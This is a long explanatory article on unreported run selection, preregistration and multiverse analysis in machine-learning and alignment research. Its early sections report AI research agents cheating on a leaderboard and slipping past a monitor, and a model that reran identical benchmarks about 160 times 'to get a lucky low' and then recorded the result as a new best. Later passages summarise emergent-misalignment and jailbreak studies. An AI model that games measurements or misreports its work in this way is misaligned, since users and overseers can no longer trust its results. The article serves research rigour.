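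To check whether the gains were real, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The method at the top of each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. The comparison with human researchers is weaker. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 people and trained each with three seeds, but the people couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

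The 2.4 percent figure can't serve as an estimate for human researchers. The agents were competing on a leaderboard and often described their cheating in writing, whereas a person who reruns an experiment leaves no transcript showing why. The monitor may also have missed cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more determined agent could cherry-pick runs.

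Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes similar behaviour in a different task, where a user had asked the model to make some code run faster. At the end of the work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", in which it reran identical code to get a favourable measurement. In its notes, it gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a measurement of 7.473 as a new best. Its reasoning included a plan to try eight more runs "to get a lucky low".

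The record measurement was about two standard deviations below the typical one. If the noise was normal, 160 reruns had a 97 percent chance of producing at least one that low, so the new best reflected the number of attempts rather than an improvement in the code. The model repeated measurements without retraining anything, so this isn't run selection in the strict sense. Anthropic chose the case to illustrate the model's weaknesses as a researcher and considered it representative of broader issues, but gave no figure for how often it happens.

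### Why teams leave runs out

Cost is the most obvious reason for reporting few runs. Many conferences ask researchers to complete a checklist, and *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers no to the question about error bars. It discloses that its results come from single runs, explaining that repeated runs are "often prohibitively expensive" in this kind of work, and instead checks whether the same trends appear across different model sizes and set-ups.

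Researchers have less excuse for running too few seeds when their experiments are small. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats a well-known safety result, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, using five fine-tuning seeds per condition. It covered about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed in about 518 GPU-hours, or less than half a GPU-hour each. A single run of Meta's programming experiment took about 11,000 GPU-hours. However, all five seeds shared one set of training data, so the experiment didn't measure how much the results would change with new data.

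The risk of seed selection may be greatest in small, fast experiments. When a run takes half an hour, a team can easily repeat it and report every result, but it can also try seeds until one works. Readers have the least reason to accept a single seed from these experiments, because running more is easy. A team with enough compute for only one full run can't choose among ten, though it can still restart that run or pick a favourable checkpoint.

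Deadlines add to the temptation. If a run collapses a week before a paper is due, the quickest response is to restart it and describe only the run that finished. Given the time pressure in computer vision, Picard doubts that most researchers in the field have checked whether their results came from a lucky set-up. Trosten also blames the pace of the field and the weight reviewers give to benchmark scores.

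Researchers get little reward for null results. Psychology offers a rough measure of the effect, because some of its journals accept papers before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in which 96 percent of standard papers reported positive results, but only 44 percent of those accepted in advance did. Some of the gap may be because researchers submit riskier hypotheses when publication is guaranteed. Navaie thinks AI research has a similar problem, because negative results are welcome in principle but poorly rewarded.

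Selection can happen across a field even when every paper reports all of its runs. Picard points out that competing teams working on similar methods may collectively search for lucky seeds without knowing it. If ten teams each train one model with a technique that does nothing, one of them will probably see an improvement. If that team publishes and the other nine move on, the literature will contain a false success.

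Companies also have a reason not to disclose how many runs they abandoned, because the count would give competitors clues about costs, methods and failure rates. Navaie observes that academic researchers now share more of their work, and that the most worrying gaps are increasingly in commercial research, where confidentiality covers the most capable systems. Outsiders most need to know how many attempts it took to get those systems through a safety test.

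### What can be said about prevalence

Milder forms of unreported selection are probably common. Runs often collapse, and a paper can meet every criterion in Coakley and colleagues' survey without mentioning the collapsed runs. Researchers also routinely adjust settings and keep the version that scores best. They can do both without intending to mislead, and many wouldn't think of either as selection.

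It is much harder to say how often researchers deliberately reseed until a safety result looks right. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* says it "seems likely" that some researchers in its field do this under the name of fine-tuning, but offers no direct evidence. For alignment research, the published evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate. Suspicion about the field also can't show whether a particular paper selected its runs, and neither can the number of seeds it reports. A team that reports one seed may have trained only one model, while a team that reports five may have trained 20.

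A survey of researchers could estimate how common unreported selection is. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67 percent admitted to selective reporting, and suggests that a similar survey would be easy to run in machine learning. Such a survey would probably underestimate the problem, since people may not admit to selection or realise that they have done it.

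An audit of experiment logs would be more reliable, because experiment-tracking software can record every run. If auditors checked 59 papers chosen at random and found no unreported selection, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 5 percent. If they found it in 12 of the 59, the rate would probably be between 12 and 32 percent. Either estimate would be valid only if the chosen teams were required to share their logs, since teams that had hidden their selection of runs would be the least likely to volunteer.

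## Can preregistration work when training may fail?

Preregistration aims to prevent run selection, which an audit of experiment logs can detect only afterward. Researchers record their hypotheses, design and analysis rules in a dated registry entry before any results exist, so readers can later compare the paper with the plan. If the sycophancy team had registered a plan for ten seeds, readers could have asked why its paper averaged results from only three.

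In a *registered report*, the journal also commits in advance. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers assess the proposed methods and analyses before the research begins, and the full manuscript afterwards. If they approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, including null results.

Unstable training makes planning harder. A plan for 20 runs has to state what the team will do if four collapse, because otherwise the team will decide after seeing which four collapsed.

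### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, where investigators must name their main outcome in advance.

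A plausible mechanism is that preregistration stops investigators from choosing the main outcome afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one, and could have reported a success if their investigators had been free to make that measure the main outcome.

But registration and date coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, though they could rule out one alternative, a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, because about 60 percent of trials used placebos in both periods.

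*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. This may be because sponsors registered the trials they expected to go well.

In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found positive results in 96 percent of ordinary papers and 44 percent of registered reports. According to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), their ordinary papers were a random sample of 152 that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis", and they recorded only the first hypothesis that each paper tested. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of writing a plan, because authors choose whether to submit a registered report, reviewers can improve the design before data collection, and the journal has already promised to publish.

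Van den Akker and colleagues tried to isolate that effect by pairing each of 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with an unregistered study on a similar topic from the same year. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects, but they did have larger samples, and their authors more often calculated beforehand how many participants they needed.

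The method could have hidden a difference because it left out any preregistered hypothesis for which the paper reported no result. Two earlier studies did find a lower share of positive results in preregistered papers (64 percent versus 79, and 48 versus 66), but both included registered reports.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. Together, the psychology studies suggest that a promise to publish may do more than a plan alone to get null results published. A plan is still useful in training research because it shows readers how many runs a team intended to start.

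### Two proposals from 2026

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) offers a template for studies that treat AI agents as participants, for instance in economic games. Researchers using it list the exact model version, its settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome and the rule for handling refusals. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped their hypotheses.

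The template lets researchers change their plans if they write the rules for doing so in advance. In Vaccaro's example, a team adds 500 tokens of context if a pilot shows accuracy below 20 percent and switches to harder questions if accuracy is above 90 percent. A training team could commit to halving the learning rate and starting again with new seeds if three of its first five runs collapse.

Vaccaro overstates the evidence from psychology in one place. Van den Akker and colleagues did not find more null results after preregistration, but Vaccaro cites them among studies that did.

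Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to preregister, because researchers can try many versions and report only one. Even a team that can afford only one large training run can register which checkpoint and tests it will use.

Ordinary preregistration has a weakness when the subject is a public language model, because researchers can run the whole experiment before they register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it along with a list of eligible model families, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model didn't exist when they registered, they can't have tried the analysis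 on it beforehand.

To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues invented a dishonest researcher who tries 11 combinations of prompts and settings until one gives a false result. In one task, a model compares food diaries from two consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories. The second day is the correct answer about half the time, so the researcher succeeds if the model picks it in at least 53 percent of cases. Across 20 models, 44 such successes could be checked on a later model, and 32 (73 percent) failed to recur on the next one. In a second task, where models judged whether old peer reviews were AI-written, 17 of 23 successes (74 percent) failed to recur.

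The researchers also followed their own procedure. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had produced false results on the previous model, and six failed on Grok 4.20.

Their published scores suggest that few false results carried over because most were probably luck, which a fresh test removes. In the food task, 44 of 184 valid scores, or 24 percent, reached the 53 percent line. After a false result on one model, the next model reached the line 27 percent of the time, hardly more often than usual. But a false positive rate of about one in four is high. The 53 percent line is lenient, since a conventional 5 percent test on 100 diaries would require 59 percent.

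Thomas and colleagues also set rules for failures. If the software can't read a model's answer, they ask once more with identical settings and drop the item if that fails too. If more than half of a model's answers are invalid, they abandon the model and move to the next eligible one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task.

A training study should define failure as precisely as this rule does, but it should not leave out the runs that fail. Skipping a public model that can't follow the answer format probably does little harm, because its failure had nothing to do with the hypothesis. But a training run that ends in garbled text may have failed because of the technique under study, so the study has to count it.

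### Two frozen plans in practice

For their jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues registered each prediction before the experiment, along with its main measure and a rule for interpreting the result. Some predictions were wrong. They expected the pretraining data to matter at least as much as the seed in determining which jailbreaks work, but the seed mattered more. They also expected the advantage of sharing a pretraining run to shrink steadily as models grew, but it didn't.

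Their appendix lists 11 changes to the registered rules and how each one affected the reported numbers. For example, their repeat of an existing pretraining run was supposed to stay within 1 percent of the original on a standard measure of prediction error. It differed by up to 4.7 percent, but they accepted it and gave three reasons. They had also promised to stop and diagnose the problem if their safety training failed a certain check. It failed, and they began training more models before they had found the cause. Readers may disagree with these decisions, but without the plan and the log, nobody outside the team would know about them.

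Chang and colleagues registered an analysis that turned out to be badly designed. They planned to group pairs of attack templates by the gap in their average success over six models, then count how often the two templates in a pair switched order between two of those models. For small gaps, this method produces extra reversals by construction. The reversal rate was 58.5 percent between pretraining runs and 18.6 percent within one run, a ratio of 3.1. After seeing this, they regrouped the pairs by the gap on a single model, and the ratio fell to 1.5, below the 2 they had predicted. They published both versions and stated that they had chosen the second after seeing the data.

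Preregistration is less useful if the prediction is vague. One preregistered prediction was that the share of reversed comparisons between datasets would be "not negligible", but it set no threshold, so almost any result would satisfy it.

Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on alignment failures and required them to write a short paper about each method before training. The paper gave the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system froze this paper under a permanent identifier and attached it unchanged when the score arrived. A monitor rejected any paper that didn't match the code or left out a detail someone would need to repeat the run. If an agent edited its code after approval, it had to get approval again.

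Freezing the paper stops an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing the score, but the agent could still write more papers and select among them. A human team could do the same by registering many small studies and publishing one. The leaderboard in this experiment protects readers by listing every method, including the ones that failed.

### A sample plan

The sycophancy team could treat its ten runs as a pilot and register a new study. The plan below compares the same reinforcement learning with and without the new reward. The thresholds are illustrative.

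| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Number of seeds | 20 runs with the new reward and 20 without, started alternately. The team draws the seeds from a public source of random numbers after it registers the plan. It adds no runs after seeing results. |
| Collapse | Accuracy on a held-out set of maths problems falls below half its earlier best and stays there for 100 steps, or more than 10 percent of the final responses are unreadable. |
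| Permitted restarts | After a hardware fault, resume from the last checkpoint with the same settings. After a first collapse, roll back 200 steps and halve the learning rate. A second collapse ends the run. |
| Failed runs | Every run stays in the results. A run that ends in collapse counts as giving in on 40 percent of questions, the starting model's rate. |
| Checkpoint | Step 1,000, whatever the scores at other steps. |
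| Main measure | The share of 500 new questions on which the model gives in, averaged over the runs in each group. Nobody tests a model on them until all 40 runs have ended. |
| Reading rule | Claim a reduction only if the 95 percent interval for the difference lies wholly below zero. |
| Departures | A dated log entry for each, with the reason, the results the team had already seen and the effect on the main measure. |

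The number of runs comes from the variance budget. With the two collapsed runs scored at 40 percent, the ten pilot runs have a standard deviation of 10.9 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point reduction, the team needs

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(2.80)^2\,(10.9)^2}{10^2} \approx 19$$

runs per group, which the plan rounds up to 20. Ten pilot runs measure the spread only roughly (the 95 percent interval is about 7.5 to 20 points), so 20 could still be too few. If the team can afford only three runs per group, it can reliably detect only a drop of about 25 points, and it will know this before it spends the compute.

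The number of runs needed also depends on the measure. Chang and colleagues estimate that measuring a dataset's average jailbreak rate to within a standard error of 1 point would take 12 pretraining runs. The same precision for the response rate on harmless prompts would take 19 runs, each with two rounds of safety training. A team that wants to claim both less sycophancy and no loss of helpfulness should plan enough runs for whichever measure varies more.

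The rule for failed runs needs the most thought. A model that writes gibberish never agrees with the user, so an automatic scorer might record it as free of sycophancy. Counting a failed run at 40 percent, the starting model's rate, assumes that a developer would go back to that model. On the pilot runs, this rule gives an average of 29.2 percent, instead of the 15 percent in the team's paper. The paper should also give the number of collapses and the average of the finished runs, for readers who would train again instead of going back.

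The plan defines collapse by accuracy because reward can keep rising while a model gets worse, as it did in one of Verma's runs. The definition also excludes sycophancy scores, so nobody can declare a run collapsed because its result is disappointing.

A rollback rule that lowers the learning rate changes what the study tests. Some runs will finish at the lower rate, so the result applies to the training recipe and the rollback rule together, and another team would have to copy both to replicate the result.

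Some failures won't fit any rule set in advance. If the team finds a bug in its reward after 12 runs, it should fix the bug, start again with new seeds and report the 12 abandoned runs in the log. Continuing with the remaining 28 would mix results from two training recipes.

### Exploration, secret pilots and obsolete plans

Much safety research begins when somebody notices odd behaviour that nobody could have planned for. Vaccaro answers that researchers can publish such findings as exploratory and then register a follow-up. This works well for small models. When a run costs millions of dollars, there may be no follow-up, and the exploratory result will be the only evidence. Readers should then take the "exploratory" label as a warning not to treat the result as a measured rate.

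More seriously, a team could run its study in secret, find a version that works and then register it. Vaccaro's pilot history relies on teams being honest, although lying on a dated form is riskier than saying nothing. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show what the team tried before it.

In training research, fresh seeds give much of the protection that Thomas and colleagues get from using an unreleased model. If the team draws its seeds only after registering, it can't already know which ones are lucky. Secret pilots then do little damage, because the new runs will probably show whether the pilots found a better recipe or only lucky runs. The test questions also have to be new.

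A team could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. According to Thomas and colleagues, the AsPredicted registry blocks near-duplicate plans, and the OSF registry makes every plan public after a set period. These measures help only if somebody looks for the plans that never led to a paper.

Plans can also go out of date. A provider may withdraw a model or change it without renaming it, and by the time a long study ends, nobody may still be interested in the model it started with. Thomas and colleagues treat frequent releases as an advantage, because a researcher who registered on a random day in their study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. In their template, researchers also set rules for what to do if a model family disappears or a new one arrives.

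Waiting for a newer model without registering anything doesn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false result with at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher free to search could have found it.

Training studies are less exposed to a model being withdrawn if they start from downloaded weights, which don't change. But they are more exposed to slow review, because the experiments in a registered report can't begin until reviewers approve the plan, and a team with a reserved block of computer time may not be able to wait. Such a team could register its plan without journal review and start at once, but it would give up the journal's promise to publish.

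### A registry and a journal for safety research

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an undated forum post, proposes a registry for AI safety experiments, linked to a venue that would guarantee publication whatever the result. The registry would spare researchers from repeating each other's failures, and automated researchers could one day combine thousands of null results, which no person has time to do.

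The post then lists objections to its own proposal. A failed experiment is informative only if the people who ran it were competent, so someone would have to review the entries, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. The registry would omit private work. It could also draw attention to dangerous research, and if a team registered an experiment but didn't publish, others might infer that it had found something. The author concludes that the full version probably isn't worthwhile, and prefers small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

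Some of these drawbacks are smaller when the only goal is to detect run selection. A team can file a dated plan on an existing general registry without reviewers and keep it private until the paper appears. The plan would still show how many runs the team intended to start, although it wouldn't guarantee that a null result gets published.

The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, could offer that guarantee, but its announced scope doesn't mention registered reports. The scope does include negative results, such as impossibility theorems and refutations of published work. The journal began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. When a reader asked about accepting papers for their experimental set-up instead of their results, one of the organisers called this a low priority. The organiser thought foundational research was less vulnerable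 to publication bias than experimental psychology, and left the decision to the editorial board.

The Alignment Journal's scope would exclude many unstable training studies anyway. Its editors will reject without review any evaluation that makes no theoretical or conceptual advance, as well as unprincipled training techniques judged mainly by performance. The sycophancy study would probably fall into the second group. Registered reports would also cost more to review because they need a round of review before the experiment. In April, the journal expected to pay each reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper.

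## What does multiverse analysis add?

*Multiverse analysis* means repeating an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. A preregistered plan commits a team to one combination, but others may have been just as reasonable. For example, the sycophancy team's sample plan specifies which checkpoint to test and how to score collapsed runs. Another team might have tested the checkpoint that did best on validation data, or left out collapsed runs, and reached a different conclusion.

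### One survey, 120 analyses

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, introduced multiverse analysis in psychology. They reanalysed a survey of 275 women which had found that single women were less religious at the fertile time of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

To get that result, the original researchers had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, whom to exclude, and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" is single. Steegen and colleagues listed the reasonable options for each decision, many of them from other papers by the same research group. The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, 60 of them internally inconsistent. They ran the original test on the other 120, and only 7 gave a significant result. The 120 analyses reuse the same women,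 so they aren't independent tests, but someone who read only the published analysis could not have known how unusual it was.

A second survey, of 502 women, gave 210 valid combinations, and 88 of them showed a significant effect on religiosity. Steegen and colleagues displayed the results in a grid, which showed that much depended on how the ambiguous relationship answer was classified. When women who chose it were counted as being in a relationship, the effect mostly disappeared. A clearer question in the next survey would remove the need to classify that answer and reduce the 210 combinations to 70.

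Preregistering a single combination would not have exposed this problem, because the others would have gone untested. Researchers can preregister the whole set instead.

### Specification curves and searches for the best setting

*Specification curve analysis* is similar to multiverse analysis but adds a statistical test. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, sorted the estimates from lowest to highest, and marked under each one the choices that produced it. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant.

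Simonsohn and colleagues test the curve as a whole by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, so that any remaining link between names and deaths is a coincidence. They repeat the shuffle many times, rerun all 1,728 analyses each time, and count how often the resulting curve is at least as extreme as the real one. Steegen and colleagues' version has no overall test.

Hyperparameter search tries many combinations of settings but keeps only the best one. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) compared this kind of search with multiverse analysis, which explores how results vary across settings, on a small classifier with two settings. Both methods began with the same trials and then ran 23 more. The search suggested that only one small region worked well, while the multiverse analysis showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where almost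 any value of one setting worked if the other changed to match. The best accuracy was similar in both cases, so someone who wanted only a good classifier would have lost little by using the search, but it would have misled someone who wanted to know whether a finding depends on the settings.

Research can also narrow the set of reasonable choices. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of testing language models by how reliably each tracks progress during training. Using several prompts helped consistently, but the best way to pose the task depended on model size. A team could use such results to justify leaving a poor test out of its multiverse.

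### Two disputes about training

Bell and colleagues used the method on two claims about how to train image classifiers. One was about *optimizers*, the rules that turn measured errors into weight changes. A 2017 paper had argued that SGD with momentum, a simple optimizer, gives better results than the popular Adam. Two later groups eliminated SGD's advantage by tuning ε, a small constant in Adam that most people leave unchanged.

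Bell and colleagues varied both ε and the learning rate. SGD did better over a broad middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better below about 0.001. The learning rate explained about 99 percent of the variation in the gap between them, and ε explained almost none. Two teams using different learning rates could therefore have reached opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Bell and colleagues still held one choice fixed by giving both optimizers the same learning rate in each comparison, whereas a practitioner would tune them separately.

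The other claim was that models trained with large batches, in which each update draws on many examples, do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate, type of model and image collection, and found no consistent penalty for large batches. On two of the three collections, accuracy held up with large batches as long as the learning rate rose too. But the evidence that batch size and learning rate interact was weak, since the results were only 1.7 times as probable under a statistical model with an interaction as under one without.

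Of the 224 trials in this second analysis, 9 failed to converge and another 115 never reached 99 percent accuracy on their training data. Bell and colleagues excluded all 124, so their conclusion covers only runs that trained successfully. But they reported these counts and marked the excluded runs on their plots, so readers can see which settings tend to fail. They trained only one model at each setting, so the differences between settings also include seed variation.

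### Fairness hacking

A team can also change a result by changing only the test. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, studied models that use US census data to predict whether someone has public health insurance. They measured unfairness between racial groups as

$$\max(\Delta_{\text{TPR}},\ \Delta_{\text{FPR}})$$

Here Δ_TPR is the largest gap between groups in the share of covered people whom the model correctly identifies. Δ_FPR is the largest gap between groups in the share of people without coverage whom the model wrongly labels as covered. A score of 0 means the model treats the groups equally, and 1 is the worst score.

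Nine design choices, such as whether the model can use race as an input, gave 61,440 combinations. Their fairness scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. The largest source of variation, at 38 percent, was the method of splitting people into training and test sets, a step few developers would connect with fairness. The interaction between that method and the cut-off for predicting coverage accounted for another 31 percent. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five seeds and got very similar results.

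They then kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways, for example by merging all minority groups into one or by testing only people in Los Angeles. For about 95 percent of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the original test and a perfect 0 under another. Simson and colleagues call exploiting this choice of evaluation *fairness hacking*. It requires no retraining, so even a complete record of the training runs would not reveal it.

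These figures probably exaggerate how far honest evaluators would disagree. When a test compares many groups, the score depends on the largest gap between them, and a very small group can produce an extreme gap by chance. The smallest group made up about 0.01 percent of the data. Simson and colleagues also included practices they strongly discourage, such as dropping small groups from the test, because they had seen similar practices in published research.

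### Emergent misalignment under different choices

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely, varies from seed to seed. Two studies from 2026 found that it also depends on easily overlooked features of the training data. Each study varied a choice that could have stayed fixed, though neither was a full multiverse analysis.

*An Emergent Mirage*, published in July, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to realign it and keep it aligned, since the second round of risky advice had little effect.

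But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again. A developer who relied on the first result might have thought a few dozen safe examples were enough to repair a model. The study used one base model and reports no repeats with other seeds, so the size of the length effect is uncertain.

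In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (August 2026) tested how the format of data affects misalignment. They rewrote harmful medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as computer code that returned them, and turned insecure code into answers to people asking for programming advice. The content stayed the same, but data in code format produced less misalignment than data in advice format, with an average drop of 52.5 percent. An experimenter who used only one format could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how dangerous the content was.

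Format also affected how similar misaligned models were internally. Earlier research had found that models misaligned by different data develop nearly the same *misalignment direction*, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can remove to reduce the misbehaviour. The similarity between these directions was mostly above 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, which share a format, but −0.04 between the medical model and one trained on insecure code.

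To repair the medical model, researchers removed its own direction, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 percent to 1.30 percent. When they instead removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, the rate rose to 15.28 percent. This test used a single base model, but it shows that a repair that works for one set of training data can make a model worse after training on another. Developers relying on such a repair should test it on models trained with several kinds of data.

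The wording of the test questions mattered too. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, in 200 ways, without changing their meaning. A small AI model scored the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores had an average spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model tested. The judge in their main experiment was a larger model from the same family as the small one, and its scores for 200 answers had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings. The choice of judge could therefore also affect a result.

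### Twenty-four analyses from 30 training runs

An alignment team can feasibly run a small multiverse analysis if most of the choices it varies come after training. Suppose the sycophancy team wants to compare reinforcement learning with and without its new reward. Both versions include a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The team is unsure how strong the penalty should be, and is also unsure about three choices in how to measure the result.

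| Choice | Options | New training runs needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the penalty | Weak, medium or strong | Yes |
| Checkpoint | The last one, or the one that did best on separate validation questions | No |
| Judge | Either of two AI models that decide whether an answer gives in | No |
| Collapsed runs | Count at the starting model's rate (40 percent), or leave out | No |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses, and each one compares average sycophancy with and without the new reward. Only the penalty affects training. With five seeds for each version at each strength, the team needs

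$$3 \times 2 \times 5 = 30$$

training runs. If it trained new models for every analysis, it would need 240. Testing two checkpoints from each run on 500 questions produces 30,000 answers, and each judge reads them all.

To do this, the team has to save checkpoints throughout training and keep the answers from every run, including those that collapse. It should expect some failures. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a preregistered multiverse analysis of text-classification methods, one fine-tuned language model failed completely in 36 cases because of poor settings. Such problems were far more common than the published literature suggests.

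A run that collapses at step 600 may have a good checkpoint from step 500, so the team must decide beforehand whether that run still counts as collapsed in analyses that use the best checkpoint. If no run collapses, both ways of handling collapsed runs give the same answer, and only 12 of the analyses are distinct.

Suppose the new reward cuts sycophancy by 9 to 14 points in all 12 analyses with the first judge, but changes it by less than 2 points in all 12 with the second. The average over the 24 would be a drop of about 6 points, which matches neither judge's results. The multiverse analysis is more useful than this average because it shows that the claim depends on the judge. People could then read a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree to find out which judge is right, which would cost much less than more training.

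The 24 analyses all use the same 30 runs, so they don't provide 24 times as much evidence. With five runs per side and the pilot's standard deviation of 10.9 points, the team can reliably detect only drops of about 19 points or more. Combining the three penalty strengths gives 15 runs per side and lowers that threshold to about 11 points, provided that the reward works about equally well at each strength. With a fixed budget, every extra choice that requires retraining leaves fewer seeds for each combination of choices.

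The team could also borrow the shuffling test from specification curve analysis. At each penalty strength, it would randomly relabel five of the ten runs as using the new reward, then recompute all 24 results. After thousands of shuffles, it would know how often chance alone produces a set of reductions as large as the real one.

### How large a multiverse a team can afford

Thirty runs take little compute for a small model. At the scale of Meta's programming experiment, where one run took about 11,000 GPU-hours, they would take about 330,000. A team with enough compute for only one run of each version can still vary the checkpoint and the judge. That would reveal fairness-style hacking of the score, but it would not show how the seed or the penalty affects the result.

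Testing only a sample of the combinations reduces the compute needed for a large multiverse analysis. Simson and colleagues estimated the importance of each choice from a random 1 percent of their results, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The sample ranked the minor choices much less reliably, and 1 percent of 61,440 models is still more than 600. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts results at untested settings and used it to choose the most informative trials. Their whole project took 1,138 GPU-hours and cost about $775.

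Adding analyses of existing data takes far fewer resources than producing new data. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to produce roughly 6,000 candidate analyses, of which 4,392 passed basic checks and a review of their methods. Because analyses are this easy to produce, a large number of them is not evidence of rigour.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

A multiverse can be biased by which analyses its designers include. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other doubted some of the first team's choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link. Both teams reported many analyses, so they disagreed about which analyses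 to include rather than which result to publish.

Poor analysis options can also make a sound result look fragile. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) revisits three well-known multiverses and keeps only the analyses that fit an explicit account of what causes what. One finding still looked fragile. In the second case, the instability came from analyses that no such account supported, and in the third, the finding no longer looked fragile. A company that disliked a safety finding could add weak tests until the finding seemed to depend on arbitrary choices. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverses, cites a critique with the phrase "manufacturing of doubt" in its title.

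Rohrer and colleagues also warn against combining analyses that answer different questions. This warning applies to the sycophancy team's two treatments of collapsed runs, because one measures how well the reward works when training succeeds and the other measures what a developer can expect from a single attempt. The team should show the two sets of 12 results separately, since a gap between them does not indicate uncertainty about either.

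Even when all the options are defensible, they may not be equally plausible, so if 18 of the 24 analyses favour the new reward, that doesn't mean it has a 75 percent chance of working. Adding a third judge that nearly always agrees with the first would increase the number of analyses without adding much information. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a stricter reading, in which any result from a justified analysis remains possible, however few analyses produce it. This may be unsatisfying, but readers at least have to argue about whether a particular analysis is sound instead of counting how many analyses agree.

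*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking many researchers to suggest the options, so that one team cannot quietly add or omit them. For a safety claim, the contributors should include people who doubt it. Registering the list before training would stop the team from dropping a judge after seeing its scores.

Multiverse analysis doesn't help with runs that the team never recorded. Rohrer and colleagues count it as an advantage that a multiverse doesn't require a history of what the researchers tried, because anyone with the raw data can run the alternatives. But the raw data from a discarded training run is missing. If the sycophancy team had kept only the three models that gave in on 12, 15 and 18 percent of the questions, it could still vary the judge and the checkpoint. The results might all show a sharp fall in sycophancy, but they would all come from those three selected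 runs.

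## What should researchers disclose about every run?

Nobody can reanalyse a discarded run if the team kept no record of it. Published advice is already to keep failed runs, and a leading AI conference asks authors how much compute those runs used. Neither gives readers a count of the runs a team started, so readers can't tell whether three reported runs were the only ones or three of ten.

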